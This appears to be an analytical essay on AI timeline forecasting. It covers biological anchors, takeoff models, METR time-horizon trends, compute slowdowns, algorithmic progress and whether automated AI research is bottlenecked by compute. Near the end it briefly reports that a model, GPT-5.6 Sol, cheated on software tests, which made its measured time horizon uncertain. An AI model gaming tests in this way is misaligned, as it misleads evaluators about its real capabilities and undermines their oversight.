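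David Roodman objected to averaging anchors that contradict one another. In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, he proposed one framework with two levels of training. At the lower level, a single network learns, which resembles an animal growing up. At the upper level, researchers search through possible designs, which resembles evolution. Cotra, however, weights each anchor by the chance that it describes the workable route that needs the least compute. Averaging over rival hypotheses in this way is reasonable, but it leaves open how much compute the search for a design takes, because Cotra's estimates of training compute cover only the final run.

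The anchors also depend on scaling laws, fitted rules that relate a network's performance to its size and its data. In 2022 researchers found that data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, rather than as the 0.8 power. Cotra's model sets the size of the network by comparison with the brain, so under this finding it required more training data and gave a later date. A commenter on her revision argued that this was backwards, because the old training method still worked and a better one could only reduce the compute needed for training. The commenter is right if the goal is a certain level of performance, but Cotra is right if the goal is a network of a certain size and the brain learns about as efficiently as possible.

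Brains may not learn that way. An animal that needed twice as much data would have to live twice as long or take in information twice as fast, so evolution may have favoured large brains that learn from little data. AI developers can supply far more data, so a much smaller network might match human performance. Another commenter replied that a larger network learns faster from new data, which may be what general intelligence requires. The question is unsettled, and the answer could change the compute requirement by several powers of ten.

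The blogger nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's long report depended on one or two rough guesses, chiefly that Moore's law would continue. Astral Codex Ten argues that he was wrong about Moore's law but right that the report depended on so few guesses, since the one about algorithms turned out to decide the result. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because she entered single values for hardware prices and algorithms instead of ranges. His criticism also applies to the invented example. If the forecaster were also unsure of the supply in 2030, with a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten, her total standard deviation would rise from 2.5 to about 2.9, and hardware news would change her forecast slightly less.

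Replacing Cotra's inputs with other people's can change the result a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, questions related to her supply inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts their answers into her model but keeps her distribution for the compute needed. This lowers the chance that a developer could afford the training run by 2050 from 46% to 20%. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, so the lower figure must come from their more cautious forecasts of hardware prices, spending or both. Spending has since grown faster than even Cotra assumed.

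Cotra did not model outside events that could halt AI research, including government action. One commenter pointed out that this omission matters most if compute is the main constraint, because governments can easily find and control chip factories. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast that assumed no regulation would look badly wrong. Dates from these models are therefore conditional on governments not stopping the work.

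### When AI speeds up its own inputs

In her 2020 model, Cotra assumed that AI would not affect how fast spending grew or how fast chips and algorithms improved. Tom Davidson dropped that assumption in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder where Cotra also worked. He modelled AI as gradually taking over tasks, weighted by their economic value, including research into chips and algorithms. In his model, partial automation speeds up this research, which leads to more capable systems that automate more of it.

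In his model, progress comes from research effort, and each further improvement takes more effort than the last. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Human researchers can increase the effort only slowly, but AI can increase it quickly once it does a good share of the work. Progress then accelerates if effort grows faster than the problems get harder.

Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily do 20% of them. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth the model originally assumed, developers would take about ten years to cross that gap. His median was shorter, at three years, because of rising investment and AI's contribution to research.

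In the original model, AI automates the whole economy in around 2040. Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* changed two inputs. It raised the growth of effective compute to about 12-fold a year, which on its own moved the date to late 2034. It also lowered the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP, which on its own moved the date to 2032. Together, the two changes moved the date to late 2028 in the central case, and the average over Crox's scenarios was 2030.

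Crox based the lower requirement on existing AI systems instead of brains. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10^27 effective FLOP and could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six powers of ten more compute. A system at 2.5% has covered a little over half a power of ten, which leaves more than five and puts full automation at about 2×10^32 effective FLOP. This estimate is easier to update than a comparison with evolution, but the 2.5% is a rough judgement, and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% defensible. His aggressive scenario, which assumed 10%, put full automation in 2026, and that has not happened.

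Critics have found that Davidson's model behaves oddly. Making full automation harder can bring earlier milestones forward, because of how the model spreads tasks between easy and hard. A slower takeoff can also coincide with earlier full automation. If full automation still requires the same compute but AI starts doing useful work with less, AI has longer to speed up research. This follows logically within the model, but it depends on an assumed curve that nobody has measured. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* accepts that investment, automation and research can feed one another, but gives five independent arguments for later dates.

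The companies in Davidson's model do not choose their investments to maximise future profits, which he named as a significant weakness. *GATE* (2025), a later economic model, includes investment decisions and keeps the feedback from AI to research, but adds costs for expanding computing capacity and other capital quickly. Given the memory shortage and the long construction times for power stations, a model without such costs probably exaggerates how fast companies could add hardware as AI improves.

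### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, still compares the effective compute required with the supply available, but it bases the requirement on measurements of recent models. It uses their time horizons only to estimate, by extrapolation, how much effective compute an AI would need to automate coding. In the model, once AI can do more of the coding, AI research speeds up and effective compute grows faster.

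People can disagree about the extrapolation. In an earlier version, one of the forecasters gave a 45% chance that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, even without help from automated research. The pseudonymous critic titotal has disputed the arguments for this. A forecaster who accepts those arguments will expect coding to be automated earlier, given the same growth in compute, than one who rejects them, so new facts about chips will explain less of the difference between their forecasts.

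Compute also limits what automated researchers can achieve. AI 2027's compute forecast predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies of superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its compute. The AIs' experiments would use about 35%, nearly six times as much as running the AIs themselves, and generating training data would use another 20%.

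Forecasters disagree most here about whether AI research is limited more by a shortage of people or of chips. One commenter on Cotra's revision pointed out that some of the benchmark results that surprised forecasters in 2021 and 2022 came from fairly simple methods with enormous amounts of compute. If research is limited by the chips needed for experiments, a million extra researchers will mostly wait for chips, and slower hardware growth will delay even automated research. If it is limited by good ideas, automation could bring rapid progress on the chips a company already has. Evidence about how much researchers gain from more chips would therefore do more to narrow down the date than another estimate of the brain's computing speed.

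### Forecasting with little or no compute

Some forecasters skip the compute requirement and extend a trend in what AI can do. The time horizons that METR measured doubled about eight times between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, or once every four and a half months. Mythos Preview's time horizon was 16 hours. At the same pace, reaching a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, would take three or four more doublings, or roughly 15 months.

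Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures team guessed that serious self-improvement would need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months. It adds that this could be a very different number on METR's scale. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear results, and doing them well does not show that a system could transform the economy. Extrapolation gives a fairly precise date for reaching a score, but the link between that score and transformative AI remains a guess.

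This method uses no figures for compute, but its results may still depend on compute, because developers increased training compute about fivefold a year while time horizons were growing. If the growth in time horizons depends on that increase, extending the trend assumes that the increase will continue. Whitfill and others have modelled what happens if it does not, and the next section discusses their work.

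Surveys of experts rely even less on compute. In one survey, described in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, researchers asked experts about 32 milestones, such as providing telephone banking as well as a person. They asked for the years by which AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching each milestone, and for the chance that it would do so by 2026 and by 2036. Experts can consider factors that compute models omit, such as unreliable systems or slow adoption by companies. But the essay, which grades the answers, describes deciding when AI had first achieved something as "hard and subjective".

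A survey also gives no rule for updating its forecast after hardware news. If growth in compute halves next year, someone with a compute requirement and a supply curve can work out a new date within minutes and show which assumptions produced it. A survey's organisers would have to ask everyone again, and would not know whether the answers had changed because of chips or because of an impressive new AI model. The compute model is better for this kind of question, although its range for the requirement is so wide that the date should often change only slightly.

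## What slower growth in compute would do to the date

Growth in training compute may well slow before 2030, as lead times lengthen and buyers run short of cash. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown would affect METR's time-horizon trend. In its model, growth in time horizons slows by the same proportion as growth in compute.

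### From compute to time horizons

The model starts from the assumption that an AI's time horizon, Y, depends on its effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be almost any smooth function at this stage. For the growth of efficiency, Whitfill and colleagues use the same kind of equation as Davidson, but they measure research effort only by experimental compute E, the compute researchers use to try out new methods:

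yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A soon settles into growing at λ/β times the rate of E. If A grew faster than that, the rising difficulty of new ideas would slow it down, and if it grew more slowly, the growing number of experiments would speed it up. The paper cites an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so efficiency there should grow almost as fast as experimental compute.

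If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a laboratory's research compute, they both grow at the same rate as the total, and effective compute grows 1 + λ/β times as fast. The remaining step uses the historical record. From 2019 to 2025, both time horizons and research compute grew exponentially. In this model, that can happen only if each 1% increase in effective compute lengthened the horizon by the same percentage throughout, which makes F a power law. The result is

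growth of time horizon = c × growth of research compute

where c is a constant. Growth here means the exponential rate, so halving it turns fourfold growth a year into twofold growth.

The most important assumption is that algorithmic progress is limited by compute rather than research labour. If AI systems could improve their own methods without more chips, time horizons could grow quickly while compute stood still. The model assumes this doesn't happen, and Whitfill and colleagues say that it holds only until such a self-sustaining acceleration begins. The model also assumes that the power law continues beyond 2025. Finally, two trends can both be exponential without one causing the other. The number of researchers also grew exponentially, so a model based on researchers might have fitted the same history.

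### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the power law holds, then for a family of AI models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute, a plot of log horizon against log compute should be a straight line, with the same slope for every family. The researchers tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. For Llama they measured horizons on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. Otherwise they inferred horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

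A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906 after allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

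Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive, since it covers only two model families. It also tests only the effect of training compute. The effect of experiments on algorithms, which accounts for nearly half of the growth in time horizons, remains an assumption. Their slope implies that efficiency improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about twofold to 37-fold. If training compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold, and only the growth in compute halved, growth in time horizons would fall by about 28% rather than 50%. It falls by about 45% in another version they considered, where researchers contribute to algorithmic progress and their numbers keep growing.

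### The forecast

To forecast a slowdown, the researchers took OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030 and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. Growth in compute then stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and slows after that. In this forecast, AI can do tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than if the old trend had continued. The higher threshold matters because, as METR (2026) points out, some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

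Allowing for diminishing returns makes the delays longer. When the slope can fall as compute grows, the delay for week-long tasks goes from two years to seven, although the R² rises only to 0.972. Such a large change from a slight curve in 30 data points is a good reason not to take either figure literally. The researchers describe the scenario as mainly illustrative. Their starting trend was also too slow. If task length had doubled every seven months from GPT-5, released in August 2025, it would have reached 16 hours in early 2027, but METR measured at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026.

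### A working month, starting from 16 hours

A time horizon of 16 hours must double 3.4 times to reach a 167-hour working month. The table shows how long that takes if time horizons have been doubling every four months and growth in compute halves immediately.

| Assumption | Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth does not slow | 4 months | 13.5 months |
| It halves, but efficiency improves as before | 5.6 months | 19 months |
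| It halves, and efficiency depends on compute and researchers | 7.3 months | 25 months |
| It halves, and efficiency depends only on compute | 8 months | 27 months |

The timing of the slowdown matters at least as much as the choice among these assumptions. A slowdown delays only the doublings that are still to come:

delay = doublings left when the slowdown begins × extra months per doubling

If the slowdown begins a year after the 16-hour measurement, three of the 3.4 doublings are already complete, and the delay is about six weeks. A working year of about 2,000 hours is seven doublings from 16 hours, so more of the doublings happen during the slowdown.

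| Slowdown to an 8-month doubling time begins | Delay to month-long tasks | Delay to year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 13.5 months | 28 months |
| After 12 months | 1.5 months | 16 months |
| After 24 months | None | 4 months |

This also explains why the delay is longer at 80% reliability. An AI's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so it has further to grow when compute slows.

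The starting point can also be disputed. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too unrealistic to reveal much about automation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports on real work inside the company, where agents in October 2026 succeeded on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts their 50% horizon at just under three hours. A horizon of one working month is 5.8 doublings from three hours. A slowdown that begins in a year would then delay reaching it by 11 months instead of six weeks, if the horizon on real tasks also doubles every four months.

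Evidence on the pace of AI progress is mixed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. Progress looks faster at lower success rates. The agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months.

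A slowdown in compute would also take time to affect AI models. The theory assumes an immediate effect, but developers need time to learn how to use larger clusters, and researchers can keep finding improvements for a while with the chips they have. One researcher, commenting on an essay about slower scaling, guessed that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half. If that is roughly right, even an immediate slowdown in compute would do little to delay the date when AI can do month-long tasks.

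### What happened after 2024

The years since 2024 offer a partial test of the theory. Growth in chip sales fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year. If world chip sales determined the growth of time horizons, their doubling time should have lengthened, but it shortened. METR (2026) put it at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

This model's input, though, is the research compute of a single laboratory, not world sales. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, about 3.5-fold a year. Fourfold growth in research compute would shorten a 196-day doubling time for time horizons only to about 180 days. By 2025 OpenAI was also using half of its compute to serve users, so its research compute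 may have grown less than fourfold. Growth in OpenAI's compute can explain why time horizons did not slow along with chip sales, but not why they sped up.

Some of the speed-up may come from how METR measures. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The change alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this easy range in 2024, which would have made progress look faster that year.

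That can't be the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours nine months later. Both horizons are above the easy range, and the doubling time between them was just under four months.

Later measurements are much less precise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most recent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. But forecasters can also underestimate progress. In January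 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, and by March she thought this was far too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that AI models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

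### A one-time gain or a change of pace

Part of the speed-up could also be temporary. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. They began with little compute for this training and increased it rapidly. Once it uses a large share of total compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update, therefore expected progress to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated that the gain, if it ended soon, would bring the old trend forward by less than a year.

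The gain already looks larger than that. If the horizon had doubled every 196 days from GPT-4's three and a half minutes in March 2023, it would have reached about three hours in the spring of 2026. METR measured at least 16 hours, roughly 15 months ahead of that path. Either reasoning training has added more than was predicted in the comment, or something else is also speeding up progress.

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that something else is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation. On a version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using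 AI to speed up its own development?* reported. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

This is the strongest evidence against strict proportionality, but it has weaknesses. It measures a capability index rather than a time horizon, the investigation covered only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The speed-up is also much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The blogger Zvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

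If METR is right, the number c in the model varies, rising when better training methods or AI assistance let a laboratory get more progress from the same growth in compute. Slower growth in compute could still slow progress, because automated researchers need chips too and no leading laboratory is known to have had such a slowdown since these methods appeared. A forecaster can reasonably keep the conclusion that slower growth in compute means slower progress, while giving much less weight to the claim that halving the growth in compute halves the rate of progress.

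### Why arrival may be likeliest while compute grows fast

Even if proportionality is only approximate, a slowdown changes how a forecaster should spread her probability over the years. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) estimated that the computing speed of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, from the cluster behind GPT-4 in 2022 to the one planned at Abilene for 2026. Their cost was growing 2.35-fold a year. On that trend, the largest training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would fund unless AI had become far more valuable.

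Once spending stops growing, the computing power of training systems can grow only as fast as computing gets cheaper, which he put at 1.4-fold a year. That power would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and at the slower rate the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years. The second increase might also achieve less, because developers will have used up most natural text. A training run in 2028 could need 1,400 trillion tokens if it used an efficient design that activates only a small part of the network for each token. The largest disclosed datasets held about 40 trillion.

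Nesov concluded that if AI has not reached crucial capabilities by about 2030, reaching them might take decades. The reasoning applies to anyone who is unsure how much compute is needed. Each year of growth in compute covers part of the range of possible requirements, and faster growth covers more of it. For the earlier forecaster with a standard deviation of 2.5 powers of ten, each power of ten near her best guess holds about 16% of her probability. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it covers 1.18 of those powers of ten, or about 19% of her probability, in one year.

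Suppose growth in training compute then drops from fivefold to 1.55-fold a year. If gains in algorithmic efficiency slow in proportion, effective compute grows only about 2.1-fold a year, and the forecaster puts about 5% of her probability on each year. If algorithmic efficiency continues to triple each year, she puts about 11% on each year. Cotra gave a similar reason in 2022 for the sharp fall in her yearly probabilities after 2040.

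Transformative AI could still arrive after growth slows, because there are many slow years. At 5% each, four of them hold about as much probability as one fast year. The forecast also depends on how much compute is available when growth slows. If supply is still well below her best guess at that point, the slow decades could hold most of her probability.

### Replies to Nesov

Commenters on Nesov's essay mostly disputed the size and timing of the slowdown. One multiplied chip production by the performance of each chip and expected compute to grow about 1.56-fold a year after the slowdown, instead of 1.4-fold. Nesov had left out growth in the revenue of the largest companies. When he included it, he got a similar figure and moved the end of the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to about 2045. If the rate at which time horizons double is strictly proportional to the growth rate of compute,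 they would still double only about a third as often as at 3.55-fold growth.

Lower profit margins on chips would also make computing cheaper. Nesov calculated that this could save at most about three years, and that if prices fell soon, even more of the growth would come before 2030. Another commenter thought he might be too optimistic about the later years, because chip makers whose sales had stopped growing would also stop increasing their research budgets, which would slow improvements in chips. The researcher who expected a lag of two or three years thought progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, so the most likely years could extend past the end of fast growth in compute.

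How much a slowdown should change a forecast also depends on its cause. In Nesov's scenario, investors stop increasing their spending because AI has earned too little, which would itself be evidence that transformative AI is further away. A memory shortage would reduce the supply of compute without providing such evidence, so it should change a forecast less than a loss of funding that reduced compute by the same amount. So far, revenue is evidence against a loss of funding. Nesov thought that the winning companies' revenue might level off at around $100 billion a year each if AI did not get much better, and Anthropic's annualised revenue was already almost half of that by May 2026.

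New ideas could also arrive in years when compute is growing slowly. According to a comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, Daniel Kokotajlo has put the chance of a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman programmers within a year or two at perhaps 8% a year. If that chance does not depend on compute, the yearly probability of transformative AI would stay well above the 5% in the example even after compute growth slowed. But researchers need compute to test ideas, and a laboratory whose research compute has stopped growing can test fewer new ones at full scale.

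## Progress that does not need more chips

A laboratory whose chip supply stopped growing could still improve its models. It could find better training methods, let a model work longer on each problem, or use AI systems to do AI research. A forecaster who watched only the chips would underestimate this progress.

### Better training methods

Developers get more capability from the same compute by changing the network's design, the training data or the training procedure. To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers pick a level of performance and compare the training compute needed to reach it in different years. If reaching a score took 10^25 FLOP one year and 10^24 the next, efficiency rose tenfold. Two models rarely reach exactly the same score, so researchers usually fit a curve to data from many models and use it to estimate how much less compute later models need for the same performance.

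Published estimates of this progress run from about threefold to about 60-fold a year. Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months since 2012, or a 2.8-fold gain a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, argued in December 2025 that the gain might be as high as 60-fold a year.

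Part of the gap comes from the choice of test. Text prediction mostly reflects the first stage of training, while scores on mathematics or programming also reflect later stages, where developers have made large gains. Similarly, Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also lower prices, so these figures don't measure training efficiency, but they show how much the estimated rate of progress can depend on the milestone an analyst picks.

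Missing data widen the range further, because analysts have to estimate the training compute of the strongest models, and an error in one estimate changes the result by the same factor. If an analyst overestimates the compute of last year's model by a factor of three, a true fivefold gain will look like a 15-fold one.

The very high estimates also describe how fast developers catch up with a capability that already exists, which is easier than creating a new one. Suppose a developer reaches some score in 2025 with 10^27 FLOP, and a rival matches it a year later with a sixtieth of that, about 1.7×10^25. A run of 10^27 FLOP with the rival's methods still might not be as good as a run of 6×10^28 with the old ones. The rival may have trained its smaller model on answers written by the larger one, which nobody can do for a capability that no model has yet. Some methods may also help small models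 more than large ones.

A forecast of when transformative AI will first arrive depends on the rate of progress at the frontier, and threefold a year is a more defensible guess for that rate than 60-fold. The catch-up rate matters for predicting how soon many other developers could build the same thing, and for laws that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute.

Outsiders can't measure the frontier rate well, because nobody trains a record-sized model with last year's methods for comparison. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed this as a measure of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a base model is one that has been through only the first stage of training. Combined with the compute used to train each model, these figures would show how much of the improvement came from better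 methods. They would not include the gains from later training and longer reasoning.

### More computing per answer

Since late 2024, leading models have written out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI reports that the top score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first such models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of the new training that produces it. Reasoning also takes a lot of compute while the model is in use, and figures for training compute leave that out.

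A developer can also run many copies at once. If an agent solves a problem 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

Having ten copies of a model attempt the same problem uses ten times as much compute but requires no new training. It helps only if there is a way to tell which attempt is right, and in programming and mathematics a computer can often check. The attempts also have to fail for different reasons. If the model lacks knowledge that the problem requires, all ten copies will probably fail.

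Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that up to nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. The number of more capable agents would be far smaller. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an agent needs "probably 15x to 100x" the compute of a person using a model, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Earnings*. Huang sells the chips, so his statement is weak evidence for the exact multiple, but agents clearly use a great deal of compute.

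Inference therefore still needs chips, although counts in H100-equivalents miss part of its recent growth. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with those sold by a year earlier. Li found that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold, so capacity per unit of computing speed rose by almost 80%.

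*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index behind these figures, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once. In the modelled workload, each request comes with 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in memory, as it might when an agent is well into a long task, and the system processes about 1,000 new tokens (iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). On this workload, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of its H200. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, provided about 73% of the world's agent capacity but only half of its peak computing speed.

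The 4.6-fold figure has a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1, which reflects uncertainty about sales and the mix of chips but not errors in the estimation method. In a test with Kimi K3, a large open model, GB300s achieved only about half the predicted throughput. The growth rate is still right if older chips fall short by the same proportion, but true growth was slower if software makes better use of older chips than of GB300s.

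Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the total stock grew by a larger factor. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, should have about 2.2 times the capacity per chip of the GB300, whereas the previous step brought an eightfold increase. Memory shortages may also hurt agents more than training, because a chip with little memory can hold the earlier text of only a few long tasks. Forecasters estimating how many agents will be at work in 2027 should pay more attention to high-bandwidth memory than to total FLOP per second.

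### AI systems that do AI research

Davidson's takeoff model includes a loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. In a software intelligence explosion, this loop keeps accelerating without more hardware. News about chips would then be much less useful for forecasting, because the fastest progress would happen on chips that a laboratory already had.

Sceptics reply that automated researchers would mostly wait for chips, because nobody can tell whether a new training method works without running it on them. The researchers could plan their experiments better, but only up to a point, and progress would then slow until more chips arrived.

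Economists describe this disagreement with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If every truck needs one driver, the elasticity is zero, and extra drivers without trucks are useless. When the elasticity is below one, adding more of one input while the other stays fixed can raise output only up to a limit, but there is no such limit when the elasticity is one or higher.

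Davidson examined the argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He used a standard formula in which the pace of software progress, Y, depends on compute K and research labour L:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on compute, which he set at one half, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). With K fixed at 1 and ρ below zero, the fastest possible pace is 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. The table shows how much faster software would improve if a laboratory multiplied its research labour and kept the same chips.

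| Elasticity | ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 4.9× | 6× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | None |

An Epoch AI essay cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same figure held for AI research, even unlimited numbers of brilliant AI researchers could make software improve only about six times as fast as before. Epoch AI concluded that an explosion in software progress would end before efficiency had improved tenfold, but acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research itself. Other estimates for the wider economy put ρ, the related substitution parameter, between −1.2 and −0.15, which would limit the speed-up to a maximum of between roughly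 2 and 100 times.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson thinks these estimates are weak evidence about AI research. Economists based them on data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply it by thousands. The data also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one instead of its typical one. The median guess was six times faster.

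Economists also find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. A factory might take decades to do this. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research within days or weeks.

Davidson's most important argument about compute is that researchers need experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that the same chips can run no more of those than before. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, yet algorithmic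 progress did not slow. This counts against the claim that the number of large experiments strictly limits progress. It doesn't show that compute is unimportant, because laboratories' total compute and research staff both grew enormously over the same years.

Davidson thinks a ceiling on progress below ten times today's pace is implausible, because unlimited talent with fixed chips could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failures early and speed up every piece of software. He therefore expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0. This step depends heavily on judgement, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe the ceiling is low.

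He also writes that values in that range give similar results until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but the results in the table seem to diverge sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, software improves 10 times as fast at one end of his range and 32 times as fast at the other.

Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion, defined as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. Forethought published this as a rough research note, and the wide range is reasonable. Even the top of the range leaves a better than even chance that the largest gains will need more chips.

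### What the laboratories' own numbers can settle

To estimate the elasticity for AI research directly, economists would need cases where a laboratory's research labour grew a lot while its compute did not, or the reverse. Laboratories have mostly increased both together, so several elasticities can fit the same history. The estimate also depends on whether compute is measured as total compute, which has grown quickly, or as the number of experiments near the size of the largest model, which has fallen.

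METR's investigation at Anthropic adds a case in which AI greatly increased research labour. METR attributed about 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up to AI, so AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold. If all of that had been software progress, it would fit every row of the table, given about three to six times the old research labour. But growth in training compute accounts for perhaps half of normal progress, and AI did not speed that half up. Software would therefore have had to improve about 2.4 times as fast as before, which is more than is possible with an elasticity of 0.5. This is some evidence against the lowest elasticity in the table, but it does not help in choosing among the others.

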